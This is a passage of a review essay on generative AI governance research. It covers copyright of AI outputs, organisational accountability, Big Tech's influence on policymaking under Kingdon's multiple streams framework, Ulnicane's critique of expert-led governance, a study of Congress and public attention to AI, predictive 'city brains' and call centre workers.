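The law on outputs is more settled. Britain has long had a separate category for "computer-generated" works, but most countries protect only human creativity. In March 2025 an American appeals court denied copyright to a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler said an AI system had made on its own. Works that people make with AI's help may still qualify if they show enough human creativity, according to the Singapore consultation. The hard cases are therefore about evidence, such as whether choosing and editing twenty machine-made pictures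 amounts to authorship.

### Generative AI inside a public body

Janssen (2025), in *Responsible governance of generative AI*, focuses on the organisations that use generative AI rather than its developers. In a 2023 survey that Janssen cites, 75% of companies were considering banning generative AI. A different survey a year later found that 97% of organisations allowed it. Staff can now write reports on subjects they barely know, which Janssen compares to giving car keys to someone who can't drive.

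Janssen describes generative AI in an organisation as a complex adaptive system, a term for things like flocks of birds, in which many parts influence one another and nobody can predict the whole from any single part. Here the parts include staff, data, software, suppliers, rules and the public. Suppose a ministry uses AI to draft policy papers, and one paper contains an invented figure. An official quotes the paper in another document, and a later model is trained on both. No single person made the whole mistake, and correcting the software alone won't remove it.

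Since no single body can control all these parts, Janssen wants organisations to guide the system with a few simple principles. A benefits office that wanted AI to draft its decisions would start with public values, such as fair treatment, and ask whether it should use AI for this at all. Obeying the law isn't enough. When a Dutch benefits agency followed the letter of the law and refused payments to certain groups, some of those people fell into poverty or took out predatory loans.

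The office would also record where its data came from, train its staff, and set up a complaints procedure and outside audits. It would keep several safeguards because any one may fail, and test them in a sandbox before the system affected real people. Janssen advises organisations to reduce complexity first, which for this office might mean approving one tool instead of ten.

This is useful advice, but Janssen bases it on theory and earlier literature, without testing the principles in a working organisation. He also exaggerates how much a system changes through use. Many models stay the same between releases, however many people use them, and an office can often ask its supplier to keep a fixed version. Testing is therefore more practical than it would be if systems changed constantly.

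The most debatable proposal is joint accountability. Janssen argues that neither developers nor users can be held accountable for machines that learn autonomously, because they cannot control how the machines behave. Janssen therefore proposes that the user organisation, the developer and the software supplier should accept that they are accountable to each other and share the consequences. Abungu's argument about negligence counts against this proposal, and it applies to the organisation that installs such a system as well as to the developer.

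Shared accountability may also leave nobody accountable. Janssen recognises part of this danger, warning that the partners may have no "countervailing powers", meaning people with the authority and motive to object. Janssen suggests making a specific person responsible for defending each public value, such as privacy or fairness, with the power to refuse a project.

That should help inside the office, but it does less for the woman who wrongly loses her benefits, because the partners are accountable to each other and she isn't one of them. She needs one body that must hear her complaint, correct the decision and pay her. The British rule for self-driving cars, under which the insurer pays first, is a better model. A benefits office could likewise pay her at once and then claim the money from its software supplier, if the contract allowed it.

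## Who shapes AI policy, and who is left out?

Governments ignore most proposals for regulating AI. To explain why some succeed, several of the journal's authors use the multiple streams framework, which the American political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984.

Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains conditions that officials have come to see as problems, often because of a worrying statistic or a focusing event, such as a disaster. The policy stream contains proposals, which experts revise and recombine until some look workable, affordable and acceptable. The politics stream contains elections, interest groups and the public mood. According to *Value Change, Value Conflict, and Policy Innovation*, an article on Indian electricity policy, the streams develop fairly independently. An issue reaches the government's agenda when somebody joins the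 streams during a window of opportunity, when the government is unusually willing to act. Kingdon called a person or organisation that works to join them a policy entrepreneur.

In March 2023, the British government planned to leave AI to existing regulators. That spring, prominent researchers warned that AI could endanger humanity, which gave officials a new problem. AI safety researchers had already proposed that governments test the most advanced models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who wanted Britain to lead in technology, hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November and announced a testing institute. In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) found that the perceived threat to humanity had changed Britain's approach. The researchers who promoted both the warning and the remedy were acting as policy entrepreneurs.

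### Big Tech in every stream

Khanal and colleagues argue in the 2025 issue that the largest technology companies undermine the independence of the streams, because the same few companies are active in every stream.

Big Tech companies influence which problems get attention by hiring leading researchers, funding academics and running the platforms where people read the news. DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics*, a commentary on Khanal and colleagues' article, cites Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had publicly raised concerns about new kinds of AI. It also says Amazon owns the Washington Post, but the owner is Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Khanal and colleagues think this influence encourages "technological solutionism", the belief that social problems have technical answers. For example, a health ministry with long waiting lists might look for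 an AI system before it considers hiring nurses.

The companies also have an advantage when governments compare proposals. They already own the digital infrastructure, so their products look cheap and practical, and a minister can buy one with little political trouble. In politics, they pay lobbyists, finance political actors and hire former officials. Khanal and colleagues add a technology stream to Kingdon's three. Earlier accounts of a technology stream focused on innovation, but in theirs the companies use their control of technology mainly to serve their own interests.

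They treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event because it suddenly drew attention to generative AI and accelerated the concentration of power in these companies. It was an unusual one because, unlike a plane crash that exposes an airline's failure, it alerted governments to a problem but also advertised the product. ChatGPT also came from OpenAI, then a much smaller company than Google, and threatened Google's search business. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers, which fits the argument about concentration better.

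Khanal and colleagues track the companies' growing involvement in research and their spending on lobbying. Other counts show similar trends. The share of papers presented at leading AI conferences that had at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

Meta spent $26.29 million on American lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.89 million and Alphabet, Google's parent, $13.10 million. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) puts the total for 11 large technology companies at more than $105 million. It also reports that 406 lobbyists mentioned data centres in their filings in 2025, up from 78 in 2023. The spending totals cover everything the companies lobby about, including tax and competition law, so they overstate spending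 on AI.

### "Super policy entrepreneurs"

In their 2026 article, Khanal and colleagues call these companies "super policy entrepreneurs". They present the term as an ideal type, a simplified model to compare with real cases. Such a company is prominent in every stream, has influence at every stage of policymaking, from setting the agenda to evaluating the results, and works across many policy fields, whereas a drug company concentrates on health. Microsoft, for example, can sell software to a hospital, a school and an army, and each may later rely on that software to judge whether a policy has worked.

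Taeihagh told NUS that the authors had expected more clashes between companies and governments. They found "symbiosis" instead, because governments want AI for their own work and big companies own or control most leading models. Taeihagh noted that AI-related investment produced roughly half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, which gives a government a strong reason to keep the companies investing. Poorer countries have little bargaining power, so he recommends that they negotiate in regional groups.

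The article concedes that the effects depend on institutions and politics, and Taeihagh adds that states are far from passive and that a public backlash can defeat the companies. These concessions weaken the term considerably, because a company could have all three features and still lose on the laws it cares about most. "Super" is therefore a better description of the range of a company's activity than of its success.

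### Does activity amount to influence?

Showing that a company influenced a law requires comparing the government's original plan with the company's demands and the final law, then ruling out other explanations. A company that lobbies heavily may be losing, and a government may want the same thing as the company for its own reasons.

*Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* comes close to this standard. It follows Google's and Meta's activities around the European Union's Digital Services Act from the law's announcement in 2020 to its adoption. The EU wanted to constrain large platforms, but the law confirmed their position as gatekeepers. The article attributes this to the companies' success in presenting themselves as indispensable and neutral, which let them quietly shape the options lawmakers considered. This is good evidence for Khanal and colleagues' thesis, although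 it concerns only one law, which regulates online platforms rather than AI.

Other evidence shows industry's access to policymaking more clearly than its effect on policy. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 news articles and identified 249 cases that fit patterns of capture. Journalists look for suspicious cases, so the count can't show how often attempts at capture succeed. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that 15 of the 22 academics at a congressional round table on AI had ties to large technology companies. Some ties were loose, such as a link to an organisation that had received company money, and the count doesn't show what the academics said at the meeting.

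The American dispute over state AI laws shows why it is hard to infer lobbying's influence from policy outcomes. Several of the largest companies lobbied for a ten-year federal ban on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a bill. President Trump then gave the companies some of what they wanted in an executive order with a similar aim, despite what Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) describes as years of polls showing overwhelming public support for regulation. But Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, sees the administration's policy as an industrial strategy for global technological dominance. If that is right, Trump might have issued the order without any lobbying.

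Governments also acted directly against AI companies in 2026. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Musk owned a major social network and had worked in the American government, so he was active in every stream. Neither country is a great power, yet xAI restricted the image tools. Both countries restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards.

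The following month, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, punishing the company for refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The dispute shows that governments and their AI suppliers can depend on each other.

The companies don't always want the same thing either, and when they disagree, they can't all get their way. In *Capitol Hill Climbing*, cainhillier describes AI firms funding both sides of the fight over regulation. Leading the Future, an anti-regulation campaign fund, has raised more than $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

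There is strong evidence of the companies' reach, but weaker evidence that they control outcomes. They seem to do best when officials are working out technical details with little public attention. Sexualised images of children and a ban on state laws were much easier for voters to understand than the drafting of the Digital Services Act.

### Ulnicane's "governance fix"

Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix*, argues that governments have also kept the public out. She examined the first international initiatives on generative AI, beginning with the Hiroshima process of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. According to the *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* from ISED, Canada's industry department, the process has four parts: a report on risks and opportunities, guiding principles, joint projects and a code of conduct for developers.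 Ulnicane also studied the British AI Safety Summit and reports by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

Ulnicane found polycentric governance, in which several overlapping centres of decision-making cooperated, but a few developed countries dominated it. The governance initiatives dealt mainly with risk. *Governance fix for generative AI*, her summary of the article, says that much of the debate was about whether existential or immediate risks mattered more. Governments paid little attention to what the technology was for, even though companies had introduced it without clear public demand. They expected society to adapt and help reduce the risks, but not to take an active part in shaping the technology. Ulnicane uses the term "paradox of generative AI governance" because millions of people use the technology while a small group of experts governs it.

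Ulnicane's term "governance fix" comes from "technological fix", the idea that engineers can solve a social problem quickly and cheaply without involving the public. In a governance fix, experts design the rules in much the same way. Ulnicane instead recommends Responsible Innovation, in which society shares responsibility for directing technology towards useful goals and the public takes part in two-way consultation. Before choosing an AI system, a health ministry that followed this approach would ask patients and nurses which problems they wanted AI to solve. She gives governments a special role because a few companies hold so much power, and only a government can organise public participation on a large scale.

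Some risks do require technical expertise and speed. Biologists have to judge whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and publishing their test questions might be harmful. Public consultation can also be too slow for an urgent danger such as a new jailbreak. Writing an international report on the science was also a sensible task for experts. After the summit, the UK government commissioned the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair that work, with advisers from the participating countries.

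Experts can estimate how likely a harm is, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept, or for what benefit. Ulnicane's criticism applies to that decision. A government could let specialists test models immediately while the public debates which uses are worth the risk.

By mid-2025 the G7 had largely moved on from AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* reported that the summit that June gave little time to governing the most advanced models, as part of a wider shift towards innovation, sovereignty and competition. Governments were discussing the purpose of AI more openly, but they saw that purpose as national advantage, and the public was still left out even though there was less emphasis on risk.

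### Does Congress follow the public?

Ulnicane assumes that public participation would bring social concerns into AI policy. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested a related idea in the United States. The study used 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from January 2017 to December 2019.

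Schiff used keywords to identify three frames. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, the ethics frame covers harms such as bias, and the competition frame concerns rivalry with countries such as China. A message could fit more than one frame. Schiff then counted the messages each week and tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. The statistical model accounted for the similarity between one week's count and the next. Schiff also used a second model, which included all three groups at once, to test whether one group's attention came before another's.

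The table gives the main estimates for a large rise (one standard deviation) in public tweets. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Frame | Extra tweets by Congress per week | Increase over baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
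| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

A similar rise in tweets by Congress was associated with only 2.4% more public tweets, so the public seemed to lead Congress. In the second model, public attention explained 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. The percentages in the table depend on the baseline, which Schiff puts at 6.66 tweets a week for Congress. But all 1,477 tweets over 156 weeks average about nine a week, which would put the first increase nearer 16%.

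Schiff's main qualification is that the public appeared to influence Congress only on AI in general and on innovation. He found no special influence on ethics, where campaigners most want the public to be heard. The data may not support this distinction between innovation and ethics. By a rough calculation from the table, the gap between them is 0.20 tweets a week, with a standard error of about 0.26, so chance could easily explain it. Schiff does say that the ethics estimates are fairly large and that some influence is possible.

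He also warns that the results don't prove cause and effect, because an outside event could have prompted both groups to tweet. People who use the hashtag #AI are unlikely to resemble voters in general, and tweets about AI may not lead to legislation.

Ethics rose from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, but only from 5–6% to 8% of the public's. Members of Congress must have picked up the subject elsewhere, perhaps from academics, campaigners or the press. Schiff's earlier article, *Looking through a policy window*, found that advocates of AI ethics had changed how people talked about federal policy but had only partly changed the policy itself, which still emphasised economic and geopolitical goals.

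Outsiders can at least get lawmakers' attention without a budget like Meta's. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information and others described the think tank. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that the stories were as persuasive as the expert information. This suggests that people without technical training can contribute usefully to the debate, although the experiment measured legislators' engagement with the emails, not their votes.

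### Cities that plan by prediction

Cugurullo and Xu (2025), in *When AIs become oracles*, examine governments that use generative AI to predict the future and act now on those predictions. They focus on "city brains", large AI systems that help manage transport, safety, health and the environment. According to Trinity College Dublin's *New research outlines pitfalls of posthuman, AI governance*, these systems use language models to generate visions of a city's future, which policymakers use in their decisions. The practice is most visible in China and spreading in Europe.

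Cugurullo and Xu see a risk that residents will be unable to understand or challenge decisions based on these forecasts. RealKM's *Brain power* (2025), which republished a summary of their research, gives the example of predictive policing, where an error can make an innocent person a target. Even an accurate system can produce many such errors. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of one million will commit a serious crime, and the system identifies 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 future offenders and 9,990 innocent people.

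According to the summary, city brains could help run cities if their judgements remain subject to human review and democratic oversight. But an official who can't see how the system reached a forecast may simply approve it, so reviewers need the power to reject the forecast and independent evidence to check it against. It also matters which part of a city brain makes the prediction. Alibaba launched an early city brain in Hangzhou in 2016 to manage traffic, years before today's language models, so some of the dangers come from automated forecasting in general. Alibaba's role also illustrates Khanal and colleagues' point about companies that supply the solutions governments adopt.

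### Call centre workers

In *Artificial intelligence, emotional labor, and the quest for sociological and political imagination*, Oder and Béland (2025) interviewed workers at an Austrian call centre, whose jobs are at high risk of automation. They used constructivist grounded theory, which builds an explanation from the interviews instead of testing one chosen in advance. They found that flawed generative AI tools had increased the workers' emotional labour, the effort of managing their own and other people's feelings as part of a job. For instance, a customer whom a chatbot has misunderstood for ten minutes may already be angry when an agent answers.

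The article shares its title, *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and the Quest for Sociological and Political Imagination*, and its setting with a master's thesis that Béland supervised (Oder, 2023). In the thesis, workers who saw the tools fail concluded that AI wouldn't threaten their jobs soon. Oder argues that this kept them from connecting their daily frustrations with wider changes in the labour market, or from seeing those changes as political. The company's works council, which represents employees, understood the wider trend but had not made political demands about it either. Oder recommends that trade unions teach both groups about AI's effects on work, so that they can argue for their interests when employers introduce it.

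The interviews are good evidence of how these workers experienced the tools, but one call centre can't show how common the problem is. The workers' confidence may also have been reasonable, given how poor the tools were. The thesis dates from July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's launch, and refers to "flawed automated tools", while the later article calls them generative AI. If some of the tools were older chatbots, as they may have been, the findings are weaker evidence of how newer systems affect the job.
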